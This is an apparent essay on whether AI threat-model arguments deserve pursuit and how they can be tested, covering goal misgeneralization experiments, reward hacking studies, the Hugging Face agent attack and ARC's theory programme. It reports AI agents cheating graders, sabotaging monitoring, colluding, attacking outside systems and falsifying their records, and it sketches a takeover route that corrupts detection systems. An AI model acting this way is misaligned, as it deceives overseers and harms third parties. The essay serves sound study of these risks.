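The middle position is much less useful if nobody can recognise a promising idea before finding out whether it is true. Jamie Shaw raises this doubt in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022). *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes his summary of seven criteria that philosophers have suggested, including that an idea should be empirically fertile and conceptually viable, that it should be the most likely to be true for the least time and effort, and that it should show promise of handling the outstanding problems in its field. Shaw objects that people apply such criteria on the basis of what they already accept, and that some of the best research, such as Galileo's, did not fit what people accepted at the time.

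Shaw finds a worse problem in Feyerabend, which is that working on an idea can change the standards by which people judge it. Astronomers who judged Copernicus by Aristotle's theory of motion were using a standard that Galileo later replaced, partly to defend Copernicus. The right standards may therefore result from the research itself, in which case people can tell only afterward that it was worth pursuing.

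Alignment has the same difficulty. A funder might judge agent foundations by whether it offers anything useful about language models. If developers move to a different kind of system, or theorists discover that the ordinary notion of a goal is confused, the funder will have used the wrong test. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because predicting it would require working out the concept, and that would already be inventing it. Agent foundations is largely a search for new concepts, so its prospects should be harder to judge than those of most research.

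*What Should We Do in Science?* replies that a funder does not have to predict what scientists will discover. People pay for fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, because the experiments have a good chance of answering that question. The post also recommends mapping several possible futures and asking how a choice of research would turn out in each, as Virmajoki (2023) does in *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures*.

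The fusion example helps experimenters more than theorists, who can rarely promise an answer. Mapping possible futures is more useful to them. If existing alignment methods keep working, a funder will have wasted most of the money she spent on theory, but the sums are small. If the methods fail gradually, a theory of why they are failing could be very valuable. If they fail suddenly and soon, the theory probably won't be ready. A funder can weigh these cases without predicting any theorems, although she still has to guess how likely each case is.

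Shaw allows that people can sometimes predict the future of science with some success, but he is probably right to be sceptical about predictions for research this unusual. Judgements about what deserves pursuit may then be no more reliable than judgements about what is true. The middle position can still hold, because it needs only that mistakes about pursuit usually do less damage than mistakes about what is true. A foundation can end a bad grant after wasting a few salaries, whereas a government that accepts a false theory may spend years enforcing the wrong policy. Failing to fund a good idea is more worrying than funding a bad one, since a funder who turns down the one theory that would have worked may never find out. That is a reason to let people explore many ideas cheaply, but it doesn't make any of the ideas more credible.

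### When waiting could be fatal

Suppose an engineer estimates a 2 percent chance that a dam will burst tonight, and a burst would kill all 1,000 people in the town below. If they stay, the expected number of deaths is 20, so they should leave even though they shouldn't believe that the dam will burst. People can therefore have good reason to act on a claim they think is probably false. The middle position is mistaken if it lets people work on a threat-model argument but tells them not to act on it until they believe it.

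Ignoring complications such as attitudes to risk, action makes sense when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that probability the action would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of acting. If L is human extinction, acting can be justified even when p is fairly low, which is why S.K. can argue from a 20 percent chance of genocide. Governments accepted similar reasoning in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Supporters of the threat-model argument can add that waiting for proof is also a decision, and that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there would be no proof until the disaster happened.

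This precautionary reply works against anyone who demands certainty before acting, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. The engineer's 2 percent is based on an inspection and what people know about other dams. When L is enormous, almost any value of p will satisfy the inequality, including a made-up one. A legislator therefore needs some reason to think that her 11 percent is better than a guess, and the size of the disaster doesn't give her one.

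The dam example also leaves out a difficulty about r. Everyone agrees that leaving the valley would help, but people who disagree about the danger from AI often disagree about the remedy as well. Suppose a law requires companies to test their models before release. If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers make AI safer by finding failures and fixing them, the law should do some good. If Soares is right that tests on weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, the law may do little except reassure people, and something closer to a halt would be necessary. A halt would sacrifice far more, partly because it might delay medicines that people will die without. It might also create new dangers, for example if less careful developers ignored it. Anyone who wants to guard against the dangers on both sides has to estimate how likely each of them is, which again requires arguing about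 evidence.

The middle position therefore needs a small amendment. People may act on a theory as a possibility before they have good reason to believe it, but they should not act as if it were established. Shaw and Barseghyan allow for this by treating the practical use of a theory as a third stance, alongside acceptance and pursuit. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics every day without accepting it as the best description of the world. Their case is easier because they know where the theory works, and nobody knows where a theory of superintelligence would work.

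A legislator who treats catastrophe as a possibility should prefer reversible measures, keep looking for evidence and be open about how uncertain the odds are. A permanent halt makes this hard, because it is expensive and would remove some opportunities to learn that the danger was exaggerated. Even so, she could vote for a halt if she put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and thought the halt would work. Yudkowsky and Soares could ask for her vote without claiming that a good outcome is "vanishingly unlikely", and the claim may put off some people they could have persuaded with a lower estimate of the risk.

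## Whether threat-model arguments can be tested, and how they have fared

Anyone who gives a threat-model argument an 11 percent chance should be able to explain why the number isn't 1 or 60. The obvious evidence to check is the track record of the people who make such arguments. Critics often reply that there is no track record, because the arguments are unfalsifiable.

### What "unfalsifiable" means here

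Barnett made this complaint in 2024, in the comments under a statement of MIRI's communications strategy. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at under 20 percent, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to him to put it above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. He said that they rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the disaster. He argued that if they understood AI well enough to justify such confidence, they should also be able to make some that other people could check.

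Yudkowsky answers this kind of complaint by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Commenters defended him with examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but she can predict that it will win. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easier to predict, but saw no comparably good reason to expect one particular outcome from AI. He also thought the chess example assumed that humanity and the AI would be playing a game that only one side could win.

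Another commenter pointed out that people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even if she can't say what colour it is. Similarly, the atom's half-life implies that about 29 percent of a large sample will decay in the first thirty seconds. Barnett was asking for predictions of this sort, not a complete history of the future, and that seems a fair request.

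Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Barnett exempted from the complaint because he had published detailed forecasts, replied that a theory is testable only relative to another theory. If MIRI's pessimism and Barnett's optimism predict the same observations until it is too late, they are equally untestable, and nobody can hold this against only one of them. He still thought talk of falsifiability was useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By that standard he considered MIRI better than the average intellectual, but not as good as some other people who worry about AI.

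The reply was that falsifiability is not symmetric. Suppose one person says the sky is green, another says it isn't, and a third says it could be any colour. Looking up will refute one of the first two, but no colour would refute the third. A theory compatible with more outcomes is harder to refute.

Both sides have a point. Kokotajlo's reply resembles Feyerabend's view that some facts count against a theory only when there is a rival to compare it with. But the rejoinder explains that a vague theory has a weakness even when a rival exists, because its supporters have to spread their confidence over many outcomes and so deserve less credit for the one that occurs than somebody who confidently predicted it. They can easily avoid losing credit by never saying how likely they thought each outcome was.

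One commenter noticed that MIRI's researchers had become more pessimistic over the years. If events made them more pessimistic, different events should have made them less so, which means their theory was testable. Someone replied that the researchers might have changed their minds through reasoning alone, as a mathematician can learn a theorem. That is possible, but then they can't cite the events as support.

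### How much good behaviour counts

Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a weak AI system a 90 percent chance of behaving well in some test, and an optimistic rival gives it 95 percent. A woman who considers the two theories equally likely watches ten independent tests, and the system behaves well in all of them. Her odds on the pessimistic theory are now

1 × (0.90 / 0.95)^10 ≈ 0.58

or about 0.58 to 1, which is a probability of 37 percent instead of 50. After each test, a pessimist could truthfully have said that his theory expected the result. Ten such results still took away about a quarter of her confidence.

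Bad behaviour would be stronger evidence than good behaviour. It has a 10 percent chance under the pessimistic theory and a 5 percent chance under the rival, so a single bad result doubles the odds in favour of the pessimistic theory, and it takes about 13 good results to cancel that.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand friendly chats with one model are closer to a single observation than to a thousand, because a model that behaves well in chats will probably do so every time. If the ten tests were one test repeated, the woman should lower her estimate only from 50 percent to 49. So the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI every day are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, although good behaviour by different models in different kinds of test does provide additional evidence.

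It also matters whether the tests would catch a dangerous system. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. If a badly misaligned model passes an audit about as often as a safe one, the ratio in the calculation is close to 1, and passing is very weak evidence of safety. The pessimist can use this to explain away good results, but he has to commit to his 90 percent before the test. Otherwise he can always claim afterwards that his theory and its rival gave the result the same probability.

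### Wrong goals, competently pursued

Some threat-model arguments have led to testable predictions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained system might keep its abilities in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Training finds a system that scores well on the objective programmers chose, but that system may have learned to pursue something else. The paper, which MIRI supported, reports no experiment testing this prediction.

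For example, suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward whenever it reaches a door, and all the doors are red. The agent would then earn the same reward whether it aimed for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might find the doors, or it might go efficiently to the red objects.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they call the first demonstrations of this failure. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. To find out whether the agent was looking for the end wall or just running right, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the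 wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

They found similar results in mazes. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In a maze with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Barnett had suggested this last test in 2019, so at least one critic of MIRI has helped make MIRI's worries testable.

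The 2019 argument deserves credit for this, because the agents could instead have acted incompetently in the new levels, as many trained systems do. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two outcomes formally. They count an agent as pursuing the wrong goal only if it earns little reward and the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does.

But the prediction wasn't very risky. When two goals earn the same reward in training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns, and the experimenters deliberately chose levels where the two goals would lead to different behavior. They also found that placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. An optimist can fairly count this as a success for finding failures and repairing them, although developers of a more complicated system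 may not know which feature to vary, as the experimenters did.

The experiments did not confirm the whole argument. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with mesa-optimisers, trained systems that search internally for plans that score well on an objective of their own. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate any, and an agent can run to the right without planning.

It was also unclear whether the failure occurred in language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports what was then only a conjecture, that the failure explained why InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. The same paper explains why the failure could get worse as systems improve. If an agent plans with an accurate model of the world but a biased idea of what is valuable, improving that model helps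 it reach the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since proved that the failure is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret, meaning the largest gap between what the agent scores and what it could have scored. Suppose one level in a thousand has the coin in an unusual place, and a coin is worth 10 points. An agent that always runs right loses only 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training may not correct it, but its regret on the unusual level is the full 10 points. In small grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory recommends. In this case at least, an argument about a hypothetical failure led within six years to a theorem and a partial remedy, which is roughly what Feyerabend hoped people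 would do with a weak theory.

### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking is too old to count as a recent prediction. The more interesting worry is that a system that learns to cheat in training will also behave worse in other ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reports that Anthropic found evidence for this in November 2025. Models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better, for reasons that researchers do not understand well.

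Anthropic researchers ran a larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside computer systems in simulations to steal the answers to a test. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks, so the extra training is a good candidate for the cause.

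Qi and colleagues write that they had "long been concerned" that cheating might teach a model to pursue reward by any means. That is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but the result clearly fits the concern. Evan Hubinger, one of the four, was also the lead author of the 2019 argument about wrong goals.

The experiment gave less support to the full threat model. Hacker-Opus misbehaved when there was a grader to satisfy, and appeared aligned otherwise. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task it was working on. Soares's argument is about systems that steer the world towards a result over a long period. A system that pursues a high score on its current task could do a great deal of damage, but it has no obvious reason to influence what happens after the task ends. Still, Hacker-Opus looked fine in ordinary tests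 and attacked other people's computers in unusual ones, which illustrates why passing ordinary tests is weak evidence of safety.

Researchers can also test directly which goal a model pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the coin experiment as a famous case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason. They trained OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed what it did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as its training progressed. This is the kind of test Barnett wanted, because anyone who thinks training makes models care about what users want would have expected a different result.

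One might also expect pessimists to predict that more capable models cheat more often, since they can find more ways to do it. So far the evidence is mixed. Rogero cites a report from the software company Cursor that found this pattern except in GPT models, a benchmark that found it except in Claude models, and another benchmark that found the opposite. More capable models do cheat in more sophisticated ways. Rogero deserves credit for reporting the mixed result, instead of only the alarming one, in a survey from MIRI.

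### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more serious case, which nobody staged as an alignment experiment. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions.

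The investigation had limits, but they cast little doubt on the main facts. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR says that the redactions, apart from those it notes, removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Langosco and colleagues had written in 2021 that systems pursuing a wrong goal might seek power and deceive their operators because doing so would be useful to them. The incident fits that prediction quite well. It fits Soares's ice cream analogy less well, because a passing score is close to what the training rewarded rather than an odd correlate of it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which one would not expect from a system pursuing only a high score.

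Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists this willingness to help other agents among five things she had got wrong before she joined the investigation. She had also underestimated the scale of the attack and thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Cotra takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, and almost everything that surprised her was worse than she had assumed. But because she expected trouble and was still surprised by its form, the attack confirms her general worry more than any detailed theory of how AI systems will behave.

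The incident is a problem for both sides. Some defenders of threat-model arguments had excused the lack of predictions by saying that the dangerous patterns would have no precedents until near the end. They can't keep that excuse and also cite the July 2026 incident as a precedent. The Mechanize essay said in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company and disguising what they did are much closer to such a plot than a chatbot that flatters its users.

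### Expectations that failed

The record also includes failures. One commenter under MIRI's 2024 post recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write the code for an AI that would then improve itself, and that he had dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. The field instead produced enormous neural networks that were very expensive to train. The commenter also thought it had come as a surprise that language models would mostly do what people want. MIRI's older illustrations had suggested something more like a genie that grants wishes in disastrously literal ways.

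The errors about how people would build AI seem fairly clear, and they matter because a different kind of system may fail differently. The error about obedience is harder to judge. Defenders can say that the genie stories were meant to show how hard it is to write down what people value, not to forecast how chatbots would behave. Still, anyone who learned about AI from those stories would have been surprised by how readily language models carry out vague requests sensibly.

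Language models follow instructions much better than the old stories suggest, but less well when breaking the rules is the easiest way to a high score. Rogero reproduces figures that METR published in June 2025 for a task on which a model cheated 80 percent of the time. The rate was still 80 percent when the instructions included "please do not cheat", and it was 95 percent when they included a request to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

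MIRI also got some things right. Its first blog post, from 2007, argued that intelligence is powerful, and a commenter derived from it the predictions that an AI could make money, be charismatic and cure cancer. Some of these now look correct. But they are predictions about what is possible, so a dull chatbot in 2025 would not have refuted the one about charisma. Kokotajlo adds that MIRI expected human-level AI at a time when most people dismissed the idea, and that many of those people now accept it but still reject the prediction of extinction. MIRI deserves credit for that too, but the credit doesn't automatically extend to the prediction of extinction. Another commenter made a comparison with physicists who were right to expect the Higgs boson but wrong about the theories of supersymmetry that many of them expected to accompany it.

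To score the predictions of MIRI's researchers properly, somebody would need a complete list of them, with dates and the probabilities the researchers gave at the time. Instead, people mostly have examples that MIRI's supporters and opponents remembered afterwards.

### What ape language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One of the faults it finds in the scheming research is picking out examples.

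A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and for a time researchers believed that apes could make sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest sequence had 16 signs and only repeatedly asked for an orange. The funding disappeared after Terrace published his results.

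Summerfield and colleagues argue that many claims about scheming depend on anecdotes, that many studies have no proper control condition, that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that they describe results in language that assumes the model has beliefs and intentions. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

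The complaint about controls is easiest to see in a study of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. The experimenters instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that models can underperform when told to, but it fits the dull hypothesis that models follow instructions. Another study counted cases in which a model hacked a chess game, and its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad ones. (OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games, so Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about that model.)

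They also suggest retelling the same story with less frightening details. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish its work at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way, but nobody would consider this a threat to humanity.

These criticisms are good, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously. Some of the evidence has improved since they published in July 2025. Qi and colleagues compared Hacker-Opus with the model it came from. Langosco and colleagues had already calculated, in 2021, how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see it. The Hugging Face incident was not a role-play that researchers wrote to tempt a model into misbehaving, although the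 impossible tasks put unintended pressure on the agents.

Other problems remain. One of the studies Summerfield and colleagues criticise placed a model in a fictional company where blackmail was the convenient way to reach its goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The added cases show that models misbehave outside the blackmail scenario too, but they don't by themselves show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Descriptions of model behaviour have not become much more cautious either. Cotra writes of "peer altruism" among the agents, but a reader of her essay wondered whether they were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful.

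Summerfield and colleagues think that experimenters cannot tell whether a model is scheming or obeying until somebody explains how it chooses between conflicting goals. Finding that explanation is conceptual work, which is a slight problem for people who want only experiments. Feyerabend would have called the missing explanation an auxiliary science. But Summerfield and colleagues want a theory that helps design the next experiment, and much of agent foundations does not try to provide one.

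### From a failure mode to extinction

Evidence that AI systems can fail in a particular way is not yet evidence that the failure will kill everyone. Soares's four-step argument came to a probability of about 11 percent when the first step was assigned 90 percent and each of the others 50 percent.

The experiments on coins and cheating mostly support the second step, that training instils the wrong goals. Suppose they persuade somebody to raise it to 80 percent, and Anthropic's uninformative audits persuade her to raise the third step, that tests won't reveal this in time, to 70. The total becomes

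0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

or about 25 percent, which is a large increase and should worry her. But even if she became certain of both steps, the total could not exceed 45 percent, because she would still have only even odds on the last one, that a powerful enough system leaves nothing humans value. No agent that runs past a coin or cheats on a test can tell her much about whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. To reach the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares she needs evidence about that step, and on their own before-and-after argument, nobody can safely test it.

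She should also be careful about the second step. Soares uses "wrong goal" to mean one that a system would pursue for years, at humanity's expense. An excessive interest in passing the current test is also a wrong goal, but a less ambitious one, so evidence for it should raise her estimate by less.

Cotra draws a much bolder conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her account of the rest of the way, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit more capable models to it, and corrupt the systems meant to detect them. They would gradually gain control of the company while governments came to depend on its products. One reader asked how the takeover itself would work, and thought that most of the possible mechanisms,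 such as advanced nanotechnology or a sudden robot coup, would not be available within six months.

Each stage is possible, but the incident is evidence mainly for the early ones. As Cotra acknowledges, the agents were not trying to stay hidden from people for long, and METR's investigators worked out most of what they had done. She replies that the next group of agents might be more careful, so there may never be another warning as clear as this one. That is a good reason for precaution, but if nothing further comes to light, she and her critics can both say they expected it.

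She does make one dated prediction, writing at the end of August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months. Because the claim is about capability, it won't be refuted if no such operation has appeared by the end of February 2027. AI companies could still test it by letting agents attempt one in a closed copy of the companies' systems while a team of people tries to catch them.

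## Whether theory can be corrected without experiments

AI companies could test Cotra's prediction about hidden operations at any time. Much conceptual alignment research implies no prediction that anyone could test so directly. But mathematicians find mistakes without experiments, and so do philosophers, though less reliably. If conceptual researchers can do the same, their lack of experiments matters less than critics think.

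### Looking for a story in which it fails

Paul Christiano has given the most explicit method for doing this. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. In *My research methodology*, which he wrote in 2021, he is concerned with what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training algorithm that avoids this however the facts about neural networks turn out, so he plans for the worst plausible case:

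1. Propose an algorithm for training a useful AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one that can't compete with AIs trained in the ordinary way.
3. Add detail to the story, to find out whether it contradicts itself or anything people know about the world.
4. If the story survives, revise the algorithm or think of another one, and start again.
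5. If nobody can find such a story, make the algorithm more precise and keep looking. If there is still no story, build it and see how it works in practice.

Christiano's first example is an AI that predicts what a set of cameras would show after each plan it might carry out. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show fake scenes that people would rate more highly than any real future. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but he sees no reason it couldn't, and that is enough for him to reject the algorithm.

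He next gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. But the AI might have found its model of the physical world through a search too large for any assistant to retrace. The model also predicts things that happen off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and the raters can't access those predictions. They can either refuse to use the model and lose to less cautious competitors, or use it and risk the AI deceiving them through the cameras again.

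The next revision is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's story of how this could fail involved an AI that simulates everything from atoms upwards. On closer inspection, he found that the story didn't work, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. (Agent foundations studies this same puzzle about agents inside their own world.) He therefore refuted a failure story by reasoning alone, although a similar story about a less detailed but still alien model seemed to bring the problem back.

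This partly answers Pope's complaint that nobody can tell whether an alignment argument has broken anything. For Christiano, a plausible story is enough to break an algorithm, but people can disagree about which stories are plausible. In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised much the same difficulty for the AI assistants years earlier, with the example of translators who know only one of the two languages. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves otherwise.

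That low bar is sensible if one is worried about catastrophe, but it may eliminate algorithms that would have worked in every situation that actually arises. The method can also approve algorithms that would fail, because an algorithm passes when clever people can't think of a way it could go wrong, and they may have missed one. Christiano accepts that experiments could still reveal failures nobody had anticipated. He expected applied work to need far more investment than theory even if the theory succeeded, and he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

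### What became of the programme

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first was about finding a strategy that looks good on paper and the second is about producing working methods by a deadline. Still, ARC does not claim to have found the strategy he hoped for.

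The research has also changed. ARC now wants to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings, and to use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates one reason. Suppose an AI predicts that the cameras in a vault will keep showing a diamond. The diamond may stay there, or a thief may tamper with the cameras. The pictures are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, people would have to know why the AI expects those pictures.

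Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds.

ARC has turned a small part of the plan into theorems and then tested them. To estimate a network's average output, people normally run it on many random inputs and average the results. Sometimes it is better to calculate the average directly. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of x² is exactly 1, but an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.014. Neural networks are too complicated for an exact answer, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They summarise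 the distribution of inputs by its mean, its covariances and sometimes a few further quantities that measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. They then calculate how each layer changes these numbers.

For a network with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each layer, the computing time needed for a mean squared error of order ε² grows as follows:

sampling: n² / ε²

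calculation: n / ε²

The calculation therefore outperforms sampling by a factor of about n, provided that the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. But the proof applies only to networks with polynomial activation functions (the functions neurons apply to their inputs), and it doesn't establish how wide the network must be. So Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with four hidden layers, 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function. It outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

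The weak demand for experiments is at its most reasonable here, since the experiments were easy to run and checked exactly what the proof left open. However, the networks were untrained. In an overview that ARC published, one of its researchers, giving his own view, writes that to deal with trained networks ARC has to identify the structure that training adds, and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. He says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag". ARC also hopes to tell when a model has produced a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state that hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

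The overview also contains a good example of theory correcting a plan. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights like this, nobody could explain the finished network. Discovering this problem didn't require building a deceptive network. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record new structure as it appears.

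ARC's guiding principle is harder to correct. It holds that whenever a network's behaviour differs from a reasonable estimate, there is a structural reason that a better estimate could use. If researchers can't find the reason, they can always say that they haven't looked hard enough. The claim that explanations are practical to find is easier to refute. Christiano describes ARC's current work as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year, has already become sceptical and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

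### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is probably the best-known result in agent foundations. It concerns uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rest of arithmetic, so standard probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit needs a sensible way to be uncertain about it.

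*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. The reasoner satisfies the paper's criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits.

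For example, suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 30 cents each time and paying out a dollar about one time in ten. She would gain 20 cents per share on average, and could keep doing this forever. To avoid these losses, the reasoner has to bring its price close to 10 cents.

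Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general result that, for any process that supplies the reasoner with proven theorems, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that any such reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, that it learns many mathematical patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases, and that it comes to know its own beliefs without paradox.

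Proofs can rule out ideas in this area as well as support them. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues proposed another way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The same year, Sawin and Demski proved that no computer could even approximate it.

All of this happened without experiments, and none were needed. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and does not select which statements to reason about. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. It could value every statement at 50 cents for the first billion days. So no record of a real AI's beliefs, however long, could show that the AI is not a logical inductor. The theorem is still sound mathematics, but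 using it to predict what an AI will do requires a further claim about how quickly the AI learns, which the proof does not support.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it was never clear what would count as a solution. Researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, then looked for a definition that implied them. A proof can show that the definition implies these properties, but it can't show that they are the right ones.

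### Why most goals favour power

The power-seeking theorems that Shimi used as an example have a more obvious connection with AI risk. Some researchers expect intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals are, and others reply that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They define the power an agent has in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

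POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and V*(s) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect starting from s. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average per step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

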